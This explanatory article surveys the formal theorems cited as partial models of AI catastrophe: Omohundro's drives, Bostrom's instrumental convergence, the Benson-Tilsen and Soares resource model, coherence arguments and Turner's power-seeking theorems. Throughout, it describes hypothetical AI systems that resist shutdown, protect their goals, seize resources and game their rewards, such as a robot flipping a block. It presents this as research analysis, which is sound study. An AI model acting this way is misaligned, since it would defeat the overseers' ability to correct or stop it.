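# Formal theorems cited as partial models of AI catastrophe in the 2023 debates

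## The demand for a model of AI catastrophe and the results offered in reply

Several theorems in computer science bear on the argument that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe. The argument is that a capable AI system may come to pursue a goal its makers did not intend, that most goals are easier to reach with more power and resources, and that people might then be unable to take back control. Nearly every statement of this argument is in prose, while the theorems are narrower and exact. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell showed in 2020 that a machine optimizing an incomplete statement of what someone wants can, under certain conditions, leave that person arbitrarily badly off. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in a large class of simple mathematical worlds, the best plan for most goals keeps many options open, which they interpreted as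 a tendency to seek power. Each result is a *partial model* because it covers one step of the argument and leaves the others informal.

People began to debate the value of such results in 2023, when a prominent economist complained that nobody had modelled AI catastrophe at all.

### What Cowen asked for

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University who writes for the blog *Marginal Revolution*, first criticized a single paper by Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety. Hendrycks argued that natural selection favors AIs over humans and, by Cowen's account, put the probability of doom above 80%. In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, Cowen (2023) objected that an actual model would be especially useful on this subject. Since evolutionary biology and economics have many models, he asked, why not build one for competition among AIs?

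Cowen wanted the model to include selection by customers and the economic theory of contracts. He expected people to copy and recommend the AIs that please them, as they already preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5, so AIs would evolve to please, at least for a while. Contract theory studies how a principal, such as an employer, can pay an agent whose effort the principal cannot fully observe. An agent indifferent to risk will accept pay that rises and falls with the result, and the principal may then do as well as if nothing were hidden. An agent that dislikes risk will shirk to some extent, though Cowen expected it to still do a fair amount of work in many cases. If AIs shirked altogether, people might stop investing in them, which leads back to selection by customers.

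Cowen broadened his complaint in May on the economics podcast EconTalk, in an episode he announced in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023). According to the show's description, he argued that people worried about AI needed a more convincing case. *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, transcribes the central passage. Cowen said that COVID and climate change each have many models that anyone can look at, like or dislike, and then see tested against data. He said that for AI catastrophe, after some twenty years of serious discussion, "there isn't a single model done."

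A theorem can meet the April post's demand for assumptions stated clearly enough to argue about. The comparison with epidemics and climate adds a demand for data, which a theorem about idealized agents cannot supply.

The direct replies to the forum post offered little. One commenter had built a small simulation in which alignment (roughly, how far the AIs want what people want) rises at first, then falls steeply once the AIs' skill at deception exceeds humans' capacity for oversight. The commenter sent it to Cowen and reported that they agreed it was cool but not evidence. Another pointed to *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), which builds an argument for catastrophe by 2070 from six premises, each with a rough probability, but doubted that Cowen would like them. A third thought modelling was worse than useless at this stage, arguing that nobody knows which technical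 paths lead to general AI or what preferences such a system would start with, so equations would only be a pretense of knowledge. None of the commenters mentioned a theorem. The theorems entered the 2023 debate through surveys and position papers on whether AIs would seek power, and nothing in the forum exchange suggests that anyone put them to Cowen.

### The vocabulary of the theorems

Most of the formal results use terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial, error and reward. A *state* is a complete description of the situation at one moment, such as a delivery robot's location and remaining charge. An *action* is a choice available to the agent in a state, and it leads to another state either with certainty or with fixed probabilities. A *reward function* assigns a number to each state and, in these theorems, represents the agent's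 goal. States, actions and rewards together make up a *Markov decision process* (MDP), in which the next state depends only on the present state and action.

A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state. The *optimal policy* is the one that collects the most reward over time, with later rewards counting for less. A reward *t* steps away is multiplied by γ^*t*, where γ, the *discount rate*, is a number between 0 and 1.

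A small example shows how much the discount rate γ matters. Suppose the robot can step straight into a small room that yields a reward of 1 at every step from then on, or spend two steps in an empty corridor, earning nothing, to reach a large room that yields 2 at every step. The small room is worth 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ), and the large room is worth 2γ²/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.5, the small room is worth 2 and the large room 1. At γ = 0.9, the small room is worth 10 and the large room 16.2. The two rooms are worth the same when γ² is one half, which is a discount rate of about 0.71. The robot's goal is the same throughout, but taking the corridor is worthwhile only if the robot is patient enough to have a discount rate above that.

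A theorem about optimal policies therefore concerns an agent that already has a goal and has found the best plan for it. It does not cover how a real system acquires a goal or how close it gets to the best plan.

A *proxy objective* is the goal designers give a system as a stand-in for what they want. Crawford (2023), who writes about technology and progress, retells a case from researchers at the AI company DeepMind. They wanted a simulated robot to put a red block on top of a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The robot flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. Researchers call this *specification gaming* or *reward hacking*.

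*Instrumental convergence* is the claim that many different final goals make the same intermediate aims useful. Crawford's example is a machine that calculates digits of π. More memory would help it, and it would stop calculating π if an operator shut it down or made it calculate *e* instead. It therefore has reason to acquire hardware, stay switched on and protect its goal, though nobody gave it those aims. Crawford traces the idea to Steve Omohundro, who wrote of "basic drives" in 2008, and to Nick Bostrom, who developed it in 2012.

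### Who cited which theorem

Two general arguments for AI risk brought Turner and colleagues' theorem into the debate. In one of them, Carlsmith, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, argues that power helps an agent achieve its objectives almost by definition. A footnote cites an early version of the theorem, from 2019, for a formal version of a similar argument, but Carlsmith's argument would be just as strong without it. He tries not to rely on models of utility maximization, and he treats instrumental convergence as an empirical claim that could fail, for instance if training instils habits of thought that steer a system away from plans to gain power.

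Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) gave the theorem a more prominent place in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, using it as a formal statement of the instrumental convergence thesis. A revision that cites work as late as 2024 also mentions two extensions, one by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli to some non-optimal policies and one by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár to agents that have learned a goal. For the rest of their case, Ngo and colleagues defend what they call pre-formal analysis. They argue that neural networks are effectively black boxes, so nobody can formally verify how they will behave, and that new behaviors may appear with little warning, so it would be a mistake to put off thinking about the phenomena until they can be formalized. This is a fair defense of working without a model, but in making it they concede much of Cowen's factual claim.

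In July 2023 Crawford wrote that the theorem seemed to be the main theoretical reference on power-seeking. He had gathered everything he could find that offered a theoretical or empirical basis for the idea, including all that Ngo et al. and Carlsmith had cited on it. He found one theorem and three pieces of empirical work: a set of multiple-choice questions that Anthropic researchers put to language models, a pre-release evaluation of GPT-4, and OpenAI's simulated games of hide-and-seek. He thought the theorem added little to the intuition that it is better to have options, because it concerns rewards drawn at random. He concluded that power-seeking AI had neither a strong theoretical nor a strong empirical basis and was so far only a thought experiment. By contrast, researchers had recorded dozens of cases of reward hacking.

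Three months later Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, took the opposite view of the same theorem. Hadshar divides the argument into preconditions (capable systems exist), misalignment, power-seeking and existential consequences, and examines misalignment and power-seeking. She says there are "formal proofs" that instrumental convergence holds for various kinds of AI systems, citing Turner and colleagues and both extensions. She considers the formal and theoretical case for power-seeking relatively strong for systems that are capable and goal-directed enough, but the empirical evidence weak. She judges the evidence as a whole concerning but inconclusive.

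Crawford and Hadshar agreed about nearly all the observed evidence. Both thought specification gaming was well documented, and neither had found a convincing case of a real system seeking power. They disagreed about how much weight to give a theorem about idealized agents when observations are missing. Hadshar's sources tended toward one side of that question. She interviewed six researchers, all working on existential risk from AI, and acknowledged that she spoke to no skeptics. One of them, Krakovna, guessed that perhaps 60% of the reason for concern came from conceptual arguments and 40% from empirical examples, though she admitted she had no real basis for the figures. Krakovna also co-authored one of the three proofs, so the expert opinion and formal evidence in Hadshar's review are not wholly independent.

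Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result received less attention. Hadshar lists it among theoretical demonstrations of specification gaming that hold "given certain model assumptions", but relies mainly on a database of more than 70 examples. The revised paper by Ngo and colleagues uses the result more ambitiously. They argue that if a system has learned both to be honest and to make as much money as possible, even a small gap between its notion of honesty and ours will let through some dishonest ways of making money. They cite the result to support the claim that strong optimization through such loopholes may lead to arbitrarily bad outcomes.

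The most eminent researchers to cite either result did so in October 2023, in *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, a short consensus paper by Bengio, Hinton and 22 others, including the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They cite Turner and colleagues, with three other works, where they warn that future autonomous systems could use undesirable strategies as a means to an end. (Sören Mindermann also co-wrote Ngo and colleagues' paper, which may be how the citation reached this one.) They cite Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell for the statement that more capable systems are better able to exploit weaknesses in oversight and testing. The theorem fits this statement only loosely, because it concerns an incomplete objective optimised to its limit, whereas the statement compares weaker systems with stronger ones. The two experimental studies cited beside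 it support the comparison more directly.

Elsewhere Bengio and colleagues label theoretical claims more carefully. They describe some failures, such as a system exploiting flaws in its shutdown mechanism, as "so far seen only in theoretical models", and cite the Off-Switch Game, a 2017 model by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in which a machine can either let a person turn it off or prevent them from doing so.

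### The steps a full model would need

Carlsmith's premises and Hadshar's stages differ in detail, but both form a chain in which each step is conditional on the earlier ones. A simplified version of the chain has five steps, and the third can happen in either of two ways.

| Step | Formal result that addresses it | What stays informal |
|---|---|---|
| A system acquires a goal and pursues it | None; the results start from an agent or decision procedure already in place | Whether training produces such systems |
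| The goal is wrong | None; Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the stated goal leaves something out | How often this happens, and how badly |
| Pursuing the goal means gaining power | Turner and colleagues; Turner and Tadepalli; Krakovna and Kramár | Whether real systems and surroundings resemble the mathematical ones |
| *or* ruining something the goal omits | Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell | Whether real trade-offs resemble those in the model |
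| People fail to stop it | Only fragments, such as the Off-Switch Game, with one machine and one person | Firms, governments, rival AIs, early warnings |
| The harm is catastrophic | None | Scale and permanence |

A proof can make only its own step more secure. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five steps has a 60% chance of happening given the ones before it. The chance of all five happening is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. A theorem that made one step certain would raise this to 0.6⁴, or about 13%. This calculation may mislead if catastrophe can happen by several routes, and the forum commenter who offered Carlsmith's premises had the same worry about their conjunctive form. But the existence of other routes would not make a route with doubtful steps any more likely.

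Cowen's two ingredients, selection by customers and contracts, belong to rows that the theorems leave nearly empty. Selection by customers is a claim about which goals AIs will end up with, and a contract is a way for people to keep control of an agent whose goals differ from theirs. Turner and colleagues' theorem includes only an agent and its surroundings, with no customers or employer. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model is closer because it has a principal and an agent, but the agent doesn't shirk or need to be paid. It pursues the stated objective exactly, and the damage comes from what the principal left out.

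## The "basic AI drives" and the first attempts to formalize them

The idea that a machine would seek power in pursuit of almost any goal is older than the theorems about it. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) was an early and influential statement of it. Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share several "drives", or tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. He made the argument in prose, though it relied on a theorem from economics. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares later built a small mathematical model of one drive, the acquisition of resources.

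### Omohundro's drives

Omohundro presented the paper at a conference in Memphis, using the example of a chess-playing robot. In the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he predicts that a carelessly designed chess robot would copy itself onto other machines, steal resources and resist anyone who tried to switch it off. He assumes only that the robot takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, so his argument applies whether its makers used neural networks or hand-written rules.

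The robot has reason to improve itself because a more efficient search for good moves will help it play better in every later game. A botched change could alter its goals and spoil those games, so it also has reason to study itself and work out exactly what its goals are before changing anything. Omohundro thought it hopeless to forbid self-modification. If engineers lock the robot out of its own code, the lock is one more obstacle to winning at chess, and the robot might get round it by building a second machine to do the improved calculations.

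An AI most needs clear goals when those goals conflict. For example, a robot that plays both chess and checkers must decide how much chess to give up for more checkers. Economists represent such trade-offs with a *utility function*, which assigns a number to every outcome. Omohundro argued that AIs would come to act rationally, as if they were maximizing a utility function, because inconsistent choices waste resources.

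An agent with a utility function will usually protect it from change. If someone gave a book-loving agent the goal of burning books, its future self would work against what it now values. Omohundro allowed three exceptions. A utility function might refer to its own stored value, or take up so much memory that the agent benefits from deleting part of it. An agent might also benefit from visibly changing its goals, since coming to value revenge for its own sake can deter attackers.

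The drive to avoid counterfeit reward depends more on design. Rats with wires in the pleasure centers of their brains pressed a button for stimulation and refused food. A chess robot could do something similar by raising the internal counter that records its wins. Tampering is the best plan if the robot's goal is a high number in the counter, but it achieves nothing if the goal is to win games. The drive therefore follows only if designers give the system a goal that concerns the world outside it.

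The remaining drives are self-protection and the acquisition of resources. A chess-playing robot has a reason to protect itself because it can't play if it is switched off. Space, time, matter and usable energy help with almost any goal, and the goal of winning at chess doesn't include concern for whoever loses them.

### The price of inconsistent preferences

These arguments depend on which plan scores best by the agent's present goal, so they apply to agents that choose plans in that way. The standard account of how such an agent chooses is *expected-utility maximization*. The agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome of an action by its probability, adds up the results and takes the action with the highest total. An even chance of outcomes worth 10 and 0 has an expected utility of 5, so the agent prefers it to a certain 4.

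Omohundro expected AIs to choose like this because anything else leaves them open to exploitation. Suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. If it is in Chicago, it will pay something, say $1, to move to New York. It will pay another dollar to move on to Memphis, and a third to return to Chicago. It is now back where it started and $3 poorer, though it agreed to every step. Philosophers call this a *money pump*. (Omohundro's own traveler wastes time and energy; the dollars just make the loss easier to count.)

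Economic rivals profit from such flaws, which pressures agents to remove them, and natural selection puts similar pressure on animals. But rivals can exploit only the flaws they have found. Omohundro thought a machine able to rewrite itself would look for all of its flaws in advance and remove those it could fix without using too many resources.

### Bostrom's thesis and its two claims

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, kept the idea but disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. People file tax returns to avoid trouble, for example, but we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to do so. In his version of instrumental convergence, certain aims would make agents more likely to succeed across a wide range of final goals and situations, "implying" that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His list is close to Omohundro's: survival, keeping one's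 final goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. Even a modest goal could lead an agent to acquire resources without limit. An agent told to make 32 paperclips could keep using extra resources to check that there are 32, as long as it had no better use for them.

Bostrom's word "implying" connects two claims, the first of which can be true without the second. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, calls them *goal realization*, the claim that certain things would help with many goals, and *goal pursuit*, the claim that many agents will pursue those things. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. The robbery has low utility for him once everything he values is counted. Goal realization therefore gives an agent a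 reason to acquire power, but whether the agent acts on it depends on what else it values and what it would have to give up. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that an argument for catastrophe needs an even stronger claim about how far agents would go to gain power.

Bostrom himself qualified the thesis, noting that agents without an easy way to gather resources, or with rivals of similar power, might not find expansion worthwhile. Later attempts to derive the thesis from decision theory have also supported weaker claims than those on his list. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, found that rationality alone would bias an agent with randomly selected desires towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires and, in Thorstad's summary, preserve its options. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, concluded that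 the claim about power contains "at least an element of truth" but may be of limited use for prediction.

### A world divided into regions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) sought a proof in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. They were answering, among others, critics who expected a powerful AI to leave humanity alone because resources are so abundant elsewhere. Soares was executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. MIRI announced the paper shortly before it appeared at a workshop (*New paper*, 2015).

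The model's world consists of a finite number of regions, each in some state. At every step the agent divides its resources among the regions and takes one action in each. The resources it puts into a region determine which actions it can take there. An action can change the region's state, use up resources or produce new ones. Each region's utility depends only on its state when the agent halts, and the agent's total utility is the sum over all regions. The agent follows a feasible plan that maximizes this sum.

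The agent is *indifferent* to a region if all the region's states have the same utility. A *cheap lunch* is a plan for one region that returns all the resources it borrows and at some point produces new ones, as solar panels eventually generate more energy than went into making them.

The central theorem concerns a region to which the agent is indifferent. Let *u* be the most utility the agent can get from all the other regions without resources from this one. Suppose a cheap lunch in this region would supply the resources for a plan elsewhere worth more than *u*, and the lunch borrows only resources that the plan leaves free. Then every optimal plan includes at least one resource-producing action in the region. The same conclusion holds for an agent that cares about the region if the plan elsewhere is worth more than *u* + Δ, where Δ is the difference in utility between the region's best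 and worst states.

The proof takes a few lines. An agent that takes nothing from the region gets at most *u* elsewhere, plus the utility of the region's best state. An agent that takes the cheap lunch gets more than *u* + Δ elsewhere, so it gets more utility overall even if it leaves the region in its worst state. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that the theorems are not mathematically difficult and will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious.

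"Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" illustrates its theorem with a toy world in which each region is a row of bits. A bit is 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1 to gain one unit of energy, which permanently turns the bit into an X. It can also spend one unit of energy to flip a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. The agent values 1s, with a different weight for each region.

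A small example has two regions of three bits each, a village that starts as 1 0 1 and a factory that starts as 0 0 0. The agent starts with no energy. Each final 1 in the factory is worth 1, and each final 1 in the village is worth *w*. Suppose first that *w* is zero. Using the factory alone, the agent can burn one bit and spend the energy on turning another into a 1. Burning the third would leave nothing to spend the energy on, so *u* is 1. If the agent burns all three village bits instead, it can turn all three factory bits into 1s, worth 3. This is more than *u*, so the theorem applies, and in this case every optimal plan destroys the whole village.

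If the agent cares about the village, the best plan depends on how much:

| Value of a 1 in the village (*w*) | Village at the end | Factory at the end | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | X X X | 1 1 1 | 3 |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | 1 X 1 | 1 1 X | 2 + 2*w* |
| Above 1 | 1 1 1 | 1 X X | 1 + 3*w* |

Villagers who like 1 0 1 lose at every weight, because the agent either burns the 0 or turns it into a 1. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also conclude from their general version that, whatever the agent values, it does not leave the human region alone.

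The theorem guarantees only that the agent will take something from the region, and how much it takes depends on the rules of the particular world. The village's best and worst states differ by 3*w*, so the extended version applies when 3 is more than 1 + 3*w*, or when *w* is below two thirds. At *w* = 0.6 it applies, yet the agent burns a single village bit and keeps both 1s.

The agent is the only actor in this world. Each region changes only according to its present state and what the agent does there, so any people in it are part of its state, and the agent knows in advance how they will react. The model can represent resistance only by making certain actions unavailable, wasteful or harmful to the agent's other aims. A "cheap lunch", by definition, does not leave the agent with fewer resources in the end, and in the toy world burning bits uses no resources.

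Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that their conclusion depends on how many resources an agent would use up in seizing more. An agent in their model will trade with people when trade brings in more than force does, but they think this is a reasonable expectation only while the machine is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole. In their view, anyone who thinks a stronger machine would leave Earth alone must argue that stripping it would use more resources than it yields. They find this implausible, since each square meter of land receives around 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day. But the resources used would also depend on whether people would fight back and how likely they would be to win, which the model leaves out. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, had already argued that an AI unsure of beating humanity has less motive for conflict and more for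 cooperation.

The model also covers little of Omohundro's list beyond acquiring resources. Its agent stands outside the world it acts on, so Benson-Tilsen and Soares can represent its death or its growing intelligence only through special rules, such as a state of the world after which its actions have no effect. They also consider one utility function at a time and don't ask what share of possible goals would lead to the same behavior, a question Turner and colleagues later took up in their theorem on optimal policies.

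### Thorstad's objections to the region model

Thorstad finds the result about indifferent agents plausible but unsurprising, comparing it to his own indifference to the welfare of the coffee beans he grinds every morning. The harder case is an agent that cares about people but still takes their resources to do more good elsewhere. Moral philosophers have long studied such trade-offs, and many have proposed ways to block the worst ones, such as absolute limits on what one may do to people or extra priority for the worst off. Thorstad asks why an AI sophisticated enough to overpower humanity would be too simple to follow any of these proposals.

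He also objects that someone has to choose the weights, and that designers could give the human region a large one, so that the agent would move resources into it. The two-region example partly supports him, since the agent burns factory bits to improve the village when *w* is above 1. But the villagers get 1 1 1 whether or not they wanted it, so a high weight protects people only if the utility function also describes what they value. Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt that it would, because human preferences are complicated and independent of the agent's, but Thorstad is right that their theorems don't establish this.

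One of his suggested repairs does not require a full description of human values. The agent would estimate the probability that people would judge an act morally non-catastrophic, and either multiply the act's utility by that probability or ignore the act if the probability is too low. An agent that ignored every act the villagers would probably call a catastrophe could accept a total of 1 and leave the village as it was. This would work if the estimates were accurate and designers could get the agent to apply the rule faithfully. The model cannot be used to determine whether designers could do so, because it starts with an agent that already has a utility function.

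### Must a capable AI maximize expected utility?

Omohundro's argument and the region model share the premise that a capable AI will behave as a utility maximizer, or nearly so. Omohundro's support for it was the expected-utility theorem, which goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They proved that an agent's preferences among gambles fit some utility function exactly when they satisfy four axioms:

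- *Completeness*: of any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: preferences do not run in circles, as they did between the three cities.
- *Continuity*: if the agent ranks A above B and B above C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B, and some other gamble between them is worse.
- *Independence*: if the agent prefers A to B, it still does when both come with the same chance of getting C instead.

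In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) pointed out that none of the theorems people usually cite shows that an agent who is not a maximizer will end up with less than it could have had. A commenter on the post objected that, by the same standard, Arrow's impossibility theorem about voting would not deserve its name either, because its assumptions can also fail. The comparison is fair as a point about naming, but it leaves open whether AIs will satisfy the coherence theorems' assumptions.

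To fill the gap, each axiom needs its own money-pump argument. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) offers the most extensive set. Transitivity is easy to defend this way, but completeness is harder because an agent may be unable to rank two options. Suppose it cannot rank a job in Memphis against one in New York, even if the Memphis job comes with a $1 bonus. It might swap the Memphis job with the bonus for the New York job, then swap that for the Memphis job without the bonus, and so lose a dollar. But it could avoid the loss by refusing any swap that leaves it with something worse than what it has already given up. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites a rule by Petersen that makes agents with incomplete preferences invulnerable to money pumps.

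Continuity also has weaker support, because violating it does not guarantee a loss. An agent that violates it might pay a penny to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of some terrible outcome and just as much to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk, which may be foolish.

Even if there were a money pump for every axiom, an AI might have little reason to guard against all of them. *AI prediction case study 5* argues, against Omohundro, that the theorem does not imply that an AI will be driven to become a maximizer. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* relies on the philosopher Adam Bales's conclusion that behaving as a maximizer can have considerable drawbacks and limited benefits. A flaw in an agent's preferences does no harm until someone finds it and can exploit it. Consistency also does not protect an agent from a swindler who lies to it or threatens it, and being consistent across every conceivable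 choice would take an enormous amount of computation.

Bales also points out that company boards can have circular preferences without their companies failing. Suppose Alice ranks three plans X, Y, Z, Bob ranks them Y, Z, X, and Carol ranks them Z, X, Y. By majority vote, their board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Boards vote this way in highly competitive markets, so the danger of exploitation is evidently tolerable. Bostrom had made a similar point about beliefs in 2012. An agent that does not expect to meet clever bookmakers, or that refuses to bet, loses little by holding some incoherent beliefs.

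Bales and others have also pointed out that any behavior maximizes some utility function. The traveler who pays to go round three cities might like a change of city every day, and a utility function can include the date. To predict anything, one has to restrict what the utility function may depend on. The region model does this by counting only the final state of each region. An agent that also cared how it got its resources, and never took them without permission, could be consistent and still leave the village alone. Money-pump arguments give no reason to expect one kind of agent over the other.

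The best reply makes a weaker claim than Omohundro's. Grace's *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) defends a version of it against the AI researcher Rohin Shah. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) concedes that advanced AIs need not satisfy the axioms or have goals at all, but argues that even a slightly goal-directed system loses things it values by being inconsistent, which creates some pressure towards consistency. Bales accepts a similar view, in which AIs come to behave approximately like maximizers, most closely in situations they often meet.

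Developers may add to the pressure. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning explicitly encodes an objective in the rewards it gives an agent. In *Revealed Rationality* (2026), the economist Isaiah Andrews proposes going further by giving language models made-up choice problems, checking their answers against axioms of rational choice, and penalizing violations during training. The check needs no human feedback because it compares the model's answers only with each other.

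Pressure towards consistency is not enough to meet the requirements of the region theorem, which is about exactly optimal plans. In the two-region example with *w* at zero, an agent that accepts any plan worth at least 1 can leave the village alone, while an agent that requires 2 has to burn at least one village bit. Benson-Tilsen and Soares are confident that a sufficiently powerful approximate maximizer would very probably strip the same regions if it could figure out how, but they admit that their model cannot show when an agent with limited knowledge and computing power would start to do so.

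## The theorem that optimal policies tend to seek power

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) dropped the region model's built-in resources and asked what optimal agents have in common across many goals. They proved that if a Markov decision process has certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options available. They also proved that agents that maximize average reward tend to head for larger sets of end states. Many environments in which an agent can shut down have the required symmetries.

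Alexander Turner, then a graduate student at Oregon State University, began this work after an experiment with simulated agents, as he explained in 2021 on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. When he penalized the agents for changing their ability to achieve randomly generated goals, they stopped doing damage such as pushing a box irreversibly into a corner, even though he had not specified that the box mattered. He did not know why preserving the ability to pursue random goals should also protect the things people care about, so he began working through small worlds to find out. The first version of the resulting paper, from 2019, assumed that a goal's rewards are drawn independently from the same probability distribution for every state. The 2021 version, which appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, drops that assumption.

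### The agent's options

Turner and colleagues illustrate their definitions with a world of eight states. From the start, the agent can go left, go right or shut down:

| State | Where the agent can go next |
|---|---|
| Start | Left corridor, right corridor or shutdown |
| Left corridor | L1 or L2 |
| L1 | L1 or L2 |
| L2 | L1 |
| Right corridor | R1 or R2 |
| R1 | R1 or R2 |
| R2 | R1 or R2 |
| Shutdown | Shutdown |

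The two sides are the same except that the agent can settle in either room on the right but only in L1 on the left, because L2 always sends it back.

In this world, a policy determines the agent's whole path. The policy's *visit distribution* gives the agent's total visits to each state, with a visit *t* steps from now counted as γ^*t* of a visit. Suppose the agent goes right and settles in R2. It makes one visit to the start, γ visits to the right corridor and γ² + γ³ + …, or γ²/(1 − γ), visits to R2. At γ = 0.9 these are 1, 0.9 and 8.1. They total 10, as they would under any policy, because policies differ only in how they divide the total among states.

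Multiplying the visits to each state by the reward there and adding up the results gives a policy's value. With a reward of 1 in R2 and 0 everywhere else, settling in R2 is worth 8.1. Changing the goal changes the rewards but not the visits a given policy makes, which depend only on the world. Turner and colleagues can therefore treat the visit distributions available from a state as the agent's options there, whatever its goal.

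From the start, the agent has six such options on the right, four on the left and one in shutdown. Some are never worth choosing. For instance, alternating forever between R1 and R2 cannot beat staying in whichever has the higher reward. An option is *non-dominated* if at least one reward function makes it strictly better than all the others.

### POWER as average success

In everyday speech, a person with money or friends has power because these help with many different projects. Turner and colleagues' measure, which they write in capitals to keep it apart from the everyday word, follows this idea. POWER is how well an agent could do from a state, averaged over the goals it might have:

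POWER(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average over goals of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

*V*(*s*) is the most discounted reward the agent can collect starting from state *s*, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* now. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent receives that reward whatever it does next. Otherwise a prison cell with a high reward would count as a powerful position, even though the prisoner controls nothing. The remaining rewards have weights of γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which sum to γ/(1 − γ). Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ therefore turns the total into an average per step, so POWER does not grow just because the agent counts more of the future.

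The average depends on which goals are possible and how likely each is. Suppose every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. In shutdown the agent gets the same reward forever, and that reward averages 1/2. From R1, the agent can settle in R1 or R2, so it gets the larger of two random numbers. The largest of *n* such numbers averages *n*/(*n* + 1), which gives R1 a POWER of 2/3.

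If the reward in L1 is *x* and the reward in L2 is *y*, staying at L1 is worth *x* per step. Stepping to L2 and back repeatedly is worth (*y* + γ*x*)/(1 + γ) per step, which is better exactly when *y* is larger than *x*. The best plan is therefore worth the larger of the two rewards plus γ*x*, all divided by 1 + γ. On average the larger reward is 2/3 and *x* is 1/2, so the POWER of L1 is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ).

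| | γ near 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ near 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| L1 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| R1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

A very impatient agent has as much POWER in L1 as in R1, because it cares only about the next step and has two choices for that step in both places. As the agent becomes more patient, being unable to stay in L2 becomes a greater disadvantage. Which of two people has more power can also depend on how far ahead we look, as when one roommate picks today's ice cream shop and the other picks where they will live next year.

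An action *seeks POWER* compared with another if it leads, on average, to states with more POWER. An agent can therefore seek POWER at one step and give it up at the next, as people do when they earn money and then spend it.

The measure can overstate an agent's power because it assumes that the agent knows the best plan for every goal. Someone buying a lottery ticket could choose the winning number, but few people would say that they have the power to win. Turner and colleagues raise this problem and sketch a variant that uses only the policies an agent knows about.

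### Copies, orbits and the meaning of "most"

With uniform random rewards, R1 has more POWER than L1 at any discount rate strictly between 0 and 1. But real goals don't assign uniform random rewards to states, and some clearly favor the left. To generalize about goals, Turner and colleagues needed a way to compare the two sides that did not depend on a particular distribution of rewards.

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" compares the options directly by swapping the names of the left and right corridors, of L1 and R1, and of L2 and R2. The swap turns each of the four options on the left into one of the six on the right. For example, "go left and settle in L1" becomes "go right and settle in R1". In the paper's terms, the right-hand options *contain a copy* of the left-hand ones. The copy leaves out two options, both of which end with the agent settling in R2. No swap could fit the right-hand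 options into the left, because six options can't each match a different one of four.

Swapping also applies to goals. The *orbit* of a reward function is the set containing that function and every other function made by rearranging its rewards among the states. If a goal gives a reward of 1 to one of the eight states and 0 to the others, its orbit has eight members, one for each state that could receive the 1.

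One state has more POWER than another "for most" reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many members favor the first state as favor the second. Ties count for neither side. This is weaker than the ordinary meaning of "most", because an even split satisfies it. The eight-member orbit is an example. When the agent's goal is a single known reward function, POWER measures how well the agent can do by that goal. L1 therefore has more POWER than R1 if the reward of 1 is in L1 or L2, and less if it is in R1 or R2. If it is anywhere else, both have none. Two members favor L1, two favor R1, and four are ties.

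In other orbits, more reward functions favor R1 than L1. One such orbit consists of the 28 reward functions that give 1 to two of the eight states and 0 to the rest. R1 has more POWER under 11 of them, L1 has more under 9, and they tie under the other 8. The two extra reward functions for R1 are the ones that give 1 to L2 and 1 to a state on the right. Under these, an agent in L1 could collect the reward in L2 only every other step, while an agent on the right could collect its reward at every step.

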